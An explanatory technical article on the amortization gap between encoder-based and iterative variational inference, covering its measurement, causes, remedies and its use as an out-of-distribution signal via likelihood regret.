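# Gaps between amortized and iterative inference as signals of model unreliability

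## What are amortized and iterative inference, and what is the gap between them?

Amortized inference and iterative inference are two ways of working out what a probabilistic model implies about a given input. Amortized inference uses a neural network, trained in advance on many cases, to produce an answer in a single pass. Iterative inference starts with a rough answer for that one input and improves it through repeated steps of optimization, sampling or search. The single pass takes far less computation, but its answer is often somewhat worse. Researchers call this shortfall the amortization gap. Measuring the gap takes extra computation but doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can be measured for any input and might serve as a warning sign, rising when a model's output deserves less trust.

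### Hidden causes and the posterior

A latent-variable model treats each piece of data, x, as the product of hidden causes, z. If x is a scanned digit, z might stand for which digit the writer meant and how far the handwriting leans. The model has a prior p(z), the probability of each cause before any data arrive, and a likelihood p(x|z), the probability of the data given the cause. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probabilities the model should assign to the hidden causes once it has the data:

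p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x)

The hard part to compute is the denominator, which is the probability of the data summed over every possible cause. If z can take only K values, a computer can add up K terms. When z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) note in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that neural networks generally make this integral intractable, even in fairly simple models.

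Variational inference gets round the integral by turning the problem into a search. One picks a family of manageable distributions, commonly Gaussians, and looks for the member q(z) closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z|x)],

where E_q is an average over causes drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute, so direct minimization is hopeless, but an identity helps:

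log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)), with L[q] = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

L[q] is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when causes with high probability under q explain the data well, and its second term penalises q for differing from the prior. Both terms depend only on q and distributions the model defines, so a computer can estimate them. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) explain in *Iterative Amortized Inference* that changing q to raise the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, each nat added to the ELBO reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by one nat.

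### One pass or many steps

The classical way to raise the ELBO is to optimize q separately for each input. One starts with some mean and variance for q, computes the direction in which the ELBO rises fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the ELBO stops improving. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, a study of inference in models of the brain, that this procedure has no memory, so it repeats all the work even for an input it has already processed.

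The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the repeated search with a network called the encoder, which maps data x to the mean and variance of q. The VAE's decoder is the generative model, which maps causes z to x. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) traces the idea to the Helmholtz machine of 1995, perhaps the first model with such a recognition network. It explains that this inference is called "amortized" because one set of encoder parameters serves all inputs, whereas the older method fits a separate distribution to each. The computation used for training is thus spread over every later use.

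Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the ELBO over the whole dataset, not separately for each input. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the older method, which fits a mean and a variance to each observation, with the encoder, which is meant to predict the result of that fit. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) describes a similar approach outside autoencoders, called amortized Bayesian inference, in which scientists train a network on labelled simulations and can then use it to produce an approximate posterior for new data almost at once.

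Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is also iterative, but it samples where variational inference optimizes. It moves through possible values of z by random steps, with rules chosen so that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, reports that MCMC tends to need more computation but guarantees samples that become exact in the limit, while variational inference can only find a distribution close to the target. The two methods can therefore give different results however long they run, because a long enough chain approaches the posterior itself, while an optimizer restricted to Gaussians stops at the best Gaussian.

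*Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) says that amortized and iterative inference "define a continuum", with a single step at one end and iteration to convergence at the other. Marino and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary encoder is an iterative method that stops after one step. Hybrid methods fall in between, such as the network of Tschantz and colleagues, which makes a fast guess and then refines it. On handwritten digits, ten refining steps were enough, while the same kind of network without the fast guess did not learn at all when limited to ten steps.

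### Splitting the error

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, gave the standard account of what a VAE loses by approximating. Let q be the encoder's output for an input and q* the best member of the same family for that input. Then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The left side is the inference gap, which equals the KL divergence from the encoder's q to the posterior. The first bracket on the right is the approximation gap, the error that remains when the best member of the family, q*, approximates the posterior. For example, no single Gaussian can match a posterior with two peaks. The second bracket is the amortization gap, the additional error from using the network's one-pass output instead of q*. It equals KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p), which is a difference between two divergences, not a distance between q and q*.

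The amortization gap is practical to measure because the intractable log p(x) has dropped out of that second bracket. For each image, Cremer and colleagues started a Gaussian at the prior and ran a standard optimizer on its mean and variance. They stopped when the ELBO, averaged over blocks of 100 steps, had failed to improve ten times in a row. Subtracting the encoder's ELBO from the optimized ELBO gives the gap, which ranged from about 1 nat to about 40 in their image models. To get the approximation gap as well, they had to estimate log p(x) with a much more computationally demanding sampling method that used 10,000 intermediate distributions. In any such measurement, an optimizer that stalls before reaching q* makes the gap look smaller than it is.

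The later paper *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) divides this gap in two. It uses "amortization gap" only for the loss that remains with the best encoder the architecture allows, and "optimization gap" for the distance between that encoder and the one training produced. Cremer and colleagues count both as part of the amortization gap. Their convention is more useful for judging a finished network, because a user receives the network's actual answer, whatever the cause of its shortfall.

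Amortized inference can be as accurate as fitting each observation separately. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) prove that an encoder can never do better than separate fits, because it must give identical inputs identical answers and separate fits need not. They also show that it can do equally well only if some function maps every input to its own optimum and the network is flexible enough to learn that function. Such a function exists for models in which each observation has its own hidden cause, independent of the others given any shared parameters, as in the model behind the ordinary VAE. It does not exist in general for hidden Markov models, where each hidden state depends on the one before.

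### A worked example

A model with one hidden number gives a simple example. Let z ~ N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x given z ~ N(z, 1), so that x is a noisy reading of z. The exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), whose mean is halfway between the reading and the prior mean of zero. Since this posterior is Gaussian, a Gaussian approximation can match it exactly, so the approximation gap is zero and any error in inference is amortization error.

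Suppose an encoder outputs the right variance, 1/2, and the right mean, x/2, except that it clips the mean to stay between −1 and 1. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of variance 1/2 is the squared difference between their means, so the gap is the squared difference between the encoder's mean and x/2.

| Reading x | Exact posterior mean | Clipped encoder's mean | Gap (nats) | Share of readings at least this far from 0 |
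|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 48% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.002% |

The gap averages only about 0.03 nat over readings generated by this model, but the average can be small even when the gap is large for some individual inputs.

Iterative inference quickly corrects the encoder's answer at x = 6. With the variance held at 1/2, the slope of the ELBO in the mean m is x − 2m. If each step adds a quarter of that slope to m, the mean moves from the encoder's 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, approaching 3. The first step recovers 3 of the 4 missing nats. A few steps can therefore give a fair estimate of the gap without running to convergence, at least on a problem as smooth as this one.

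A different encoder could output a mean of x/2 for every x. This function is linear, and Margossian and Blei derive a similar result for a slightly richer model with an unknown offset, where a linear function for the mean and a constant for the variance close the gap completely. The x/2 encoder has no gap at x = 6, although a reading at least that far from 0 occurs only about once in 45,000 draws. By contrast, an encoder that always outputs a mean of 1 has a gap of 1 nat at x = 0, the most probable reading. So the gap measures how far the encoder falls short of its own model's posterior, or of the best approximation to it when the family cannot reach that posterior, rather than how rare the reading is.

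### Disagreement with the model and error about the world

The gap also doesn't measure distance from the truth, because it compares the encoder's output with the model's posterior, and the model can be wrong. Suppose a faulty instrument adds 4 to every reading and the model doesn't account for this. The correct posterior is then N((x − 4)/2, 1/2). At x = 6, its mean is 1, which the clipped encoder happens to output. The gap is still 4 nats, because the encoder's output differs from the model's incorrect posterior. At x = 1, the correct mean is −1.5, but the encoder and the model both give 0.5, so the gap is zero even though both are off by 2.

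Error about the world thus has two parts. The first is the difference between the fast answer, which the encoder outputs, and the optimized belief, which the same model reaches when its own objective is optimized for that input. The second is the difference between the optimized belief and the truth. The gap measures only the first part. A faulty decoder, a bad prior and the approximation gap all contribute to the second. The two parts can also cancel, as they did at x = 6.

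Researchers can cleanly separate inference error from decoder error only when they know how the data were generated. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, using 5,000 artificial data points, each with three coordinates computed from two hidden numbers plus a little noise. They fixed the decoder to the true formula, so any remaining error had to come from inference, and measured how far the encoder's means were from the most probable hidden values. For real images, whose generating process is unknown, they had to use the ELBO instead.

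The proposal is to compute the gap for each input and treat a large value as a warning that the model's answer may be unreliable, which requires no labels. Earlier work contains parts of this idea. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists amortization gaps among the diagnostics for telling when a learned mapping is faithful to the posterior. Tschantz and colleagues trained their hybrid network on the lower digits until it needed almost no refining steps, and the number of steps rose sharply when they switched to the higher digits. This result is suggestive, but the number of steps doesn't measure the gap itself. The network stopped refining once its prediction error fell below a threshold, and its generative half had not learned the new digits either, so the count reflects errors in both the amortized inference and the generative model.

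Measuring the gap in full requires computing the optimized belief, which could then simply replace the fast answer. That would remove the encoder's share of the error and make a warning about it redundant. The gap is useful as a warning in two situations. In the first, a partial estimate that takes little compute can show which inputs are worth optimizing in full. In the second, a large gap also predicts that the optimized belief is wrong. This is the stronger claim, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. It would hold if the same unfamiliar inputs tended to cause errors in both the encoder and the decoder, which is plausible because both learn from the same data. Experiments would have to test this, and for language models it is already hard to say what the optimized belief would be.

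## How large is the gap, and what causes it?

Cremer and colleagues made the standard measurements in 2018, using VAEs trained on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 3-bit CIFAR (colour photographs with every colour value rounded to 0 or 1). To split the error for one image, they needed the encoder's ELBO, the ELBO of the best Gaussian for that image, and log p(x).

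### How the measurement works

The encoder's ELBO is the easiest to estimate. The estimate is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) over 5,000 samples of z drawn from the encoder's output.

To find the best Gaussian for each image, Cremer and colleagues searched over the means and variances of 50 hidden dimensions. They used the Adam optimizer and estimated the ELBO at every step from 100 samples. They started the search from the prior, so a poor estimate from the encoder could not trap it near a poor solution.

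The hardest of the three is log p(x). They estimated it in two ways, both of which fall below the true value on average. The importance-weighted bound draws k samples from the encoder's output and computes

log [ (1/k) Σ p(x, zᵢ) / q(zᵢ|x) ].

The importance-weighted estimate equals the ELBO on average when k = 1 and approaches log p(x) as k grows. It converges slowly if the encoder rarely samples the region where the posterior is concentrated. Annealed importance sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't use the encoder. It moves samples from the prior through a long series of intermediate distributions, each proportional to p(z) p(x|z)^β, as β rises from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). Each sample accumulates a weight along the way, and the average weight estimates p(x). The study used 100 chains per image and kept the higher of the two estimates, since both are lower bounds on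 log p(x).

To check the estimates, they used images that the model had generated. The z that produced such an image is known and is an exact sample from the posterior. Running the annealing backwards from that z gives an upper bound on log p(x). The upper and lower bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other for the digits and clothing, and within 1 nat for CIFAR. This agreement supports the estimates for real images only as far as real images resemble generated ones.

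The results for Gaussian encoders are averages over 1,000 training images, or 100 for CIFAR:

| Dataset | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

A CIFAR image has about four times as many binary values as an MNIST image, but the amortization gap on CIFAR is 28 times as large, so image size alone doesn't explain the difference. Using a more flexible variational family didn't help. A CIFAR model trained with one had an approximation gap of only 1.60 nats but an amortization gap of 42.12 nats.

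These networks were small. The encoders for digits and clothing had just two layers of 200 units, so the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest. The proportions have remained relevant for longer, and *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) still describes the amortization gap as often the dominant part of the error.

The encoder's error also varied from image to image. Cremer and colleagues plotted the posteriors of four digits in a model with two latent variables. A Gaussian fitted one digit's posterior fairly well, but for another digit the encoder's Gaussian barely overlapped the posterior.

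### Why the encoder falls short

One cause is that the encoder is too small. When Cremer and colleagues widened its layers from 200 to 500 units, the amortization gap fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of encoder size, because they trained a new decoder each time, which also changed the posteriors.

A second experiment kept the decoder of a VAE trained on MNIST and replaced its encoder with newly trained ones that had no hidden layers, so they could compute only linear functions of the image. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to read a language model's activations, have similarly shallow encoders.) With a Gaussian output, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. Adding a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns a Gaussian into other distributions, cut it to 12.86.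 The approximation gap fell by much less, from 1.91 to 0.43. Most of the benefit therefore came from the flow's extra parameters, which made the network better at prediction, and little came from the wider choice of distributions.

Some encoders leave a gap because their design discards information. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that receive n points from an unknown function and infer a hidden variable describing it. A common design averages the features of the n points, which discards information that the posterior's covariance depends on. In theory, the gap then shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. If the network also averages products of features, it keeps this information and the gap shrinks as fast as 1/n². The measured rates were close to these predictions, at n^−0.81 and n^−1.75 respectively.

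The decoder also affects the gap, because it trains alongside the encoder and can learn posteriors that the encoder can fit more easily. For the MNIST model that Cremer and colleagues trained with a Gaussian encoder, the best Gaussian came within 1.43 nats of log p(x). For the model trained with a flexible encoder, the best Gaussian was 24.6 nats below log p(x). The first decoder had learned nearly Gaussian posteriors. Larger decoders did this more easily, and the approximation gap fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.63 with four. This adaptation is one reason the amortization gap makes up so much of the total.

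It also means that a small gap can accompany a worse model. The training schedule for the models in the table above gradually phased in the entropy term, −log q(z|x). Without that schedule, the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST was only 3.05 nats, but log p(x) was about 5 nats lower. In another test, with just 1,000 training digits, the total inference gap became very small on the training images while the model's scores on test images got worse. Average gaps are therefore a poor way to decide which of two models to trust.

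### New images and overfitting

All the gaps in the table were measured on images the encoder had trained on. Cremer and colleagues also tracked the gaps on 100 training and 100 validation images from Fashion-MNIST during training. The approximation gap was about the same for both sets, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A larger encoder overfitted more. On the validation images, the model with the larger encoder had about the same log p(x) as one with a smaller encoder and a flow, but a much lower one-pass ELBO.

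In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated the encoder's contribution to overfitting. They trained a VAE on MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data, and its score on test images got steadily worse. They then froze the decoder and trained the encoder on the test images themselves, to approximate the best possible inference for those images. With the encoder retrained, the test score declined only marginally over the course of training, which showed that almost all of the overfitting was in the encoder.

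The gap depends on whether the encoder has learned to handle an input, which makes it promising as a warning signal. A detector called likelihood regret relies on this dependence. But ordinary test images have larger gaps than training images, so a threshold set on training data would raise false alarms on normal inputs.

### Refining the encoder's answer

The most direct remedy is to let the encoder make a first guess and then improve it. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, build this into training. Write λ for the mean and variance of q. For each input:

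1. The encoder outputs a first guess, λ₀.
2. Gradient ascent refines it for K steps: λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α∇ELBO(λₖ), where α is the step size.
3. The decoder's parameters change to raise the ELBO at the final λ.
4. The encoder's parameters change to raise the same final ELBO, which requires differentiating back through all K refinement steps.

Step 4 distinguishes the method from earlier hybrids, which trained the encoder on the quality of its first guess. In this method, the encoder learns to give a good starting point for refinement.

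Kim and colleagues tested iterative refinement on questions from Yahoo, where ordinary VAEs tend to make little use of their hidden variables. The ordinary VAE's q differed from the prior by only 0.01 nat, so it carried almost no information about the text. With 20 refinement steps, the difference rose to 7.19 nats. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 60.4 with refinement and 61.6 for a language model with no hidden variables.

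Refining the ordinary VAE's inference after training did not give the same benefit. Replacing its encoder with 40 steps of optimization at test time lowered perplexity only from 62.7 to 62.3. Poor inference during training had produced a weaker decoder, which later optimization could not fix. A trained model can therefore have a small gap and still perform worse because of a larger gap during training.

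Iterative amortized inference, the method of Marino and colleagues, replaces the gradient step with a learned one:

λₜ₊₁ = f(∇ELBO(λₜ), λₜ).

The procedure samples z from the current q, computes the ELBO and its gradient, and passes the gradient and the current λ to the network f, which outputs a new λ. Training adjusts f so that the ELBO is high over the whole series of steps. In a variant, f receives prediction errors instead of the gradient. These errors are the differences between the decoder's output and the data, and between z and the prior mean, each divided by the corresponding variance. This variant reached better solutions when only a few steps were available.

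Marino and colleagues' method lowered the negative log-likelihood on MNIST from 84.14 to 83.84 nats without changing the decoder's architecture. The improvement was larger on RCV1, a collection of news text represented as word counts, where perplexity fell from 323 to 285. These scores are for whole trained models, so the gains reflect better decoders as well as better inference.

Later work has varied the scheme. In *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) average the importance weights from all the refinement steps, whereas earlier methods kept only the last. This consistently gave better models. Pollastro and colleagues use a second network to adjust the encoder's parameters for each input, instead of a refinement loop.

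One can also leave the gap open and correct for it, as *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* does for models of how patients respond to drugs. Its algorithm draws samples from a heavy-tailed distribution centred on the encoder's output and weights each by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under that distribution. It then updates the model with the weighted samples. The paper proves that the model's parameters converge to a stationary point of the likelihood itself, with no assumption about how well the encoder has learned.

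### The case for a weaker encoder

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, argue for the opposite approach, restricting the encoder. They note that training a VAE maximizes the log-likelihood minus the encoder's average divergence from the posterior. This divergence term penalizes decoders whose posteriors are hard to predict. A weaker encoder strengthens the penalty, which can stop the decoder from overfitting when data are scarce.

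Researchers restricted the encoder either by adding random noise to its input during training, which forces similar images to receive similar posteriors, or by capping the size of its weights. On MNIST test images, noise cut the total inference gap from 8.54 nats to 6.34 and improved the log-likelihood by about half a nat. A larger encoder raised the gap to 11.32 nats and lowered the log-likelihood by half a nat. Too much restriction also hurt performance, because the model then underfitted.

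On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the same treatment improved the log-likelihood by 1 nat, but the inference gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. Again, the average gap and model quality moved in different directions.

Zhang and colleagues address the same overfitting by also training the encoder on images from the decoder, which can generate an unlimited number. Generated images are never quite like real ones, so in practice they use an equal mixture of both. This doesn't change the model or the compute needed to run it.

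Refinement spends extra computation on each input, while restriction tries to improve the one-pass answer on inputs the encoder hasn't seen, so the two are less opposed than they sound. The evidence counts against enlarging the encoder until it fits the training set perfectly and expecting the gap to stay closed on new data.

### What can corrupt the measurement

An experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates how far off the measured gap can be when the optimizer stops short of q*. They generated short sequences from a known model with two hidden variables and fixed the decoder to that model, so that only inference could differ. The negative ELBO (lower is better) was 21.77 for an ordinary encoder and 22.33 after 20 optimization steps from a random start. This gives a measured gap of −0.56 nat, although the gap cannot, by definition, be negative. The semi-amortized method reached 20.13 with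 the same family of Gaussians, so the true gap was at least 1.64 nats.

More optimization steps would help, though not always enough. Marino and colleagues note that plain gradient ascent is sensitive to the step size, and on MNIST their learned optimizer reached higher ELBOs on average than conventional optimizers. Local optima are another problem. If a posterior has two peaks and the encoder's output is near the lower one, an optimizer that starts from that output may stay at that peak, and the measured gap will then be almost zero. Starting from the prior removes the dependence on the encoder's output but can also lead to the lower peak. The safest course is to run the optimizer from several starting points, including the encoder's output, and keep the best result. Apart from sampling noise, the estimated gap then cannot be negative, and any error is an underestimate.

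The measured gap also depends on when iterative inference is stopped. Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, treated inference as complete when the quality of the reconstructed image stopped changing, which took between 69 and 95 steps in their models. In two of the three models, the hidden variables kept changing after that, and roughly another 10% of them became zero. A stopping rule based only on reconstruction quality can therefore miss part of the change in the hidden variables.

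Errors in log p(x) affect only the approximation gap, but they can be large relative to it. The flexible CIFAR model's approximation gap is 1.60 nats, which is not much larger than the 1-nat uncertainty in its check.

Inference is probably harder to optimize on unusual inputs. If so, the measured gap will understate the true gap most on those inputs, where a warning would be useful.

### Do less amortized models cope better with new inputs?

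In a 2025 version of their paper, Vafaii and colleagues go further than the hybrids by removing the encoder. Their main model represents hidden causes as counts, like the spikes of neurons, and infers them by natural gradient descent, in which each step accounts for how much it changes the distribution, not just its parameters. They train the decoder's parameters through the whole sequence of steps.

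Vafaii and colleagues trained this model on MNIST digits and tested it on rotated digits, letters, Omniglot characters and small greyscale photographs. It reconstructed all of these more accurately than the semi-amortized model of Kim and colleagues and the iterative amortized model of Marino and colleagues. The semi-amortized model, which relies less on amortized inference than the iterative amortized one, was the better of those two. They conclude from this ordering that "the less amortized the inference process, the better the generalization capability."

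The ordering has exceptions. A fully amortized model beat both hybrids at classifying rotated digits from the hidden variables, and lost only to the model with no encoder. In a separate test on ordinary digits with simpler decoders, the fully amortized model classified best, at 97.9% against 96.5%, although its reconstructions were much worse.

The models being compared also differed in several ways. The encoder-free model used counts, while the hybrids used Gaussians, and it ran for up to 1,000 steps at test time, against defaults of 20 and 5 for the hybrids. More steps alone would not have closed the gap, because the hybrids levelled off early or, in one case, became unstable. But the encoder-free model also learned features that resembled short edges, which are useful for drawing almost anything, while the fully amortized model's features resembled whole digits. Some of the encoder-free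 model's advantage may therefore come from its decoder.

Reconstruction is a limited test of reliability. If a model trained on digits accurately redraws a photograph, it has found hidden values that fit the pixels, but those values may carry no accurate information about what the photograph shows. The study also did not measure an amortization gap on these unfamiliar images, since each model had its own decoder. Measuring it would require comparing one trained model's fast answer with its optimized belief on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

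## Does the gap reveal inputs unlike the training data?

In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) compared a trained VAE's fast amortized estimate with its optimized estimate on familiar and unfamiliar images. They wanted a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data) because the obvious method had failed.

Generative models often assign high probability to images unlike their training data, which should get a low one, so a model's own likelihood is an unreliable way to detect such images, although it is the obvious one. Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things such as dogs and trucks, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The VAE's likelihood was equivalent to 4.12 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 images and 3.63 bits for house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher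 probability. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the average log-likelihood was about 1,000 nats higher for the house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher likelihood, at 2.49 bits. The same reversal appeared in Glow, a normalizing flow, and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time.

### Why unfamiliar images can get high likelihoods

Part of the explanation is that some images are simply easier to predict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihood that a model p_θ gives to images from a distribution p:

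E_p[log p_θ(x)] = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ p_θ).

H(p) is the entropy, which is larger for more varied and less predictable images. The KL term measures how badly the model fits them. House numbers fit a CIFAR-10 model worse than CIFAR-10 photographs do, which lowers their likelihood, but they also have less entropy, which raises it. If the difference in entropy is larger than the difference in fit, the model assigns the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. This agrees with *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), which describes the reversal as strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues still regard the ultimate cause as unresolved.

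In high dimensions, an input can also have a higher density than any training example and still be nothing like them. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all draws from it land about 55 units away. *Machine Learning* (2025) applies this to normalizing flows, which can assign higher density to unfamiliar data that lie closer to the peak along directions in which the training data vary little.

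Better generative models don't necessarily detect unfamiliar data better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example with familiar data from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar data from N(2, 1). Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case scores above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Likelihood under the exact model, N(0, 1), gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model with its mean far below zero gives 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihood to larger values, while the exact model also assigns low likelihood to large negative values. The paper reports that a diffusion transformer, a much stronger kind of image model, can fail catastrophically as a detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* found that partly trained models mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones.

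Reconstruction error, the other traditional signal for autoencoders, can miss inputs unlike the training data because a flexible autoencoder can learn to copy almost anything. For example, the CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues reconstructed house numbers well.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues proposed a score based on how much the model's inference can improve on a single image:

1. Run the encoder on the image and estimate log p(x), using samples from the encoder's output.
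2. Freeze the decoder.
3. Raise the ELBO for this image alone, by adjusting either the encoder's weights or the mean and variance it produced.
4. Estimate log p(x) again, using samples from the optimized distribution.
5. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

The term "regret" comes from online learning, where it means the difference between a learner's result and the best it could have achieved in hindsight. Regret should be low for images like the training data, because the encoder's output should already be close to the best available, and higher for unfamiliar images, where there should be more room for improvement.

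As defined in the paper, likelihood regret is the optimized ELBO minus the encoder's ELBO, which is exactly the amortization gap. The procedure as run only approximates this gap, because steps 1 and 4 estimate log p(x) with the importance-weighted bound, while step 3 optimizes the ELBO. With many samples, that bound partly corrects for a poor encoder, which tends to shrink the difference between the two estimates.

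The optimizer also stops early. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the mean and variance directly, they ran 300 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. An Adam step is rarely much larger than the learning rate, so each mean could move by only about 0.03, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. This version therefore measures how steeply the ELBO rises near the encoder's output more than it measures the full gap. It still worked almost as well as adjusting the encoder's weights, which suggests a partial estimate of the gap can be enough for detection.

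The subtraction removes log p(x), and with it the direct advantage that simple images have. The table gives AUROCs for the version that adjusts the encoder's weights, with 5,000 familiar and 5,000 unfamiliar images per test. The last column shows a competing score, which corrects the likelihood using the image's size after PNG compression.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Regret | PNG-corrected likelihood |
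|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 |

Regret did better than guessing on every pair. The PNG correction did slightly better than regret on house numbers but failed on noise, because noise barely compresses and the correction more than offset the noise's low likelihood. Regret was weakest on scenes and faces. A threshold that caught 80% of the scenes would also flag 46% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 18% for a threshold that caught 80% of the house numbers.

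Discarding the likelihood makes detection worse when the likelihood already works well. For a VAE trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.924 for likelihood regret.

### Why the decoder must stay frozen

Xiao and colleagues also tried optimizing the encoder and decoder together for each image. The AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195, and on noise from 0.994 to 0.002. With the decoder free to change, the model can fit any single image, so the improvement no longer measures how well the encoder handled it. A frozen decoder limits the improvement to what the trained model can already express through its hidden variables. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the familiar photographs improved more than the house numbers, plausibly because the photographs started with lower likelihoods and had more room to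 improve.

Model size mattered less. Quadrupling the channels in each layer lowered the AUROC on house numbers to 0.79 but raised it on faces from 0.714 to 0.753. Xiao and colleagues found that their larger VAEs overfitted. The encoder-retraining experiment of Zhang and colleagues showed that overfitting can make an encoder worse on new images, even those from the familiar set. This raises the regret of images the detector is supposed to pass. Changing the weight of the KL term in training from a tenth to ten times its usual value made little difference.

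### Later tests and competitors

Li and colleagues retested likelihood regret in 2024 with a different VAE, which used 200 hidden variables and another model of pixel values. They averaged results over five runs and included dataset pairs that the original study had not tried. Their own detector, Resultant, appears in the last column.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Regret | Resultant |
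|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.855 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.349 | 0.883 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.705 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.748 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.999 |

The two main results held up. But Xiao and colleagues had described regret as free of failure cases, and it clearly failed with the CIFAR-100 model. Regret detected most house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but did worse than chance when the model was trained on CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of small photograph sorted into 100 classes instead of 10. Because the score changed this much between such similar training sets, anyone relying on it would need to check it on each new model first.

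Resultant beat regret on all ten pairs in the study without optimizing anything for the individual image. It corrects the ELBO by replacing the prior with a distribution fitted, after training, to the encoder's codes for training images, and by adding a term for image complexity, based on how many components a simple compressor needs to reproduce the image. Li and colleagues also argue that a new detector should never do worse than plain likelihood, and point out that regret does not guarantee this.

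*The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2021) changes the prior before training. A standard Gaussian prior pulls all codes towards the origin, where they crowd together. The tilted prior has its highest density on a sphere of radius τ, so the encoder can spread codes over the surface. The detection score is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes of unusual length. Floto and colleagues chose this one-pass score partly for speed, since regret takes much longer to compute than a single pass through the VAE. Xiao and colleagues report that regret takes under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one careful likelihood estimate. That is acceptable for occasional checks but slow for a system that handles many images a second. Floto and colleagues also describe ROSE, a related score that measures how much an input would change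 the model's parameters.

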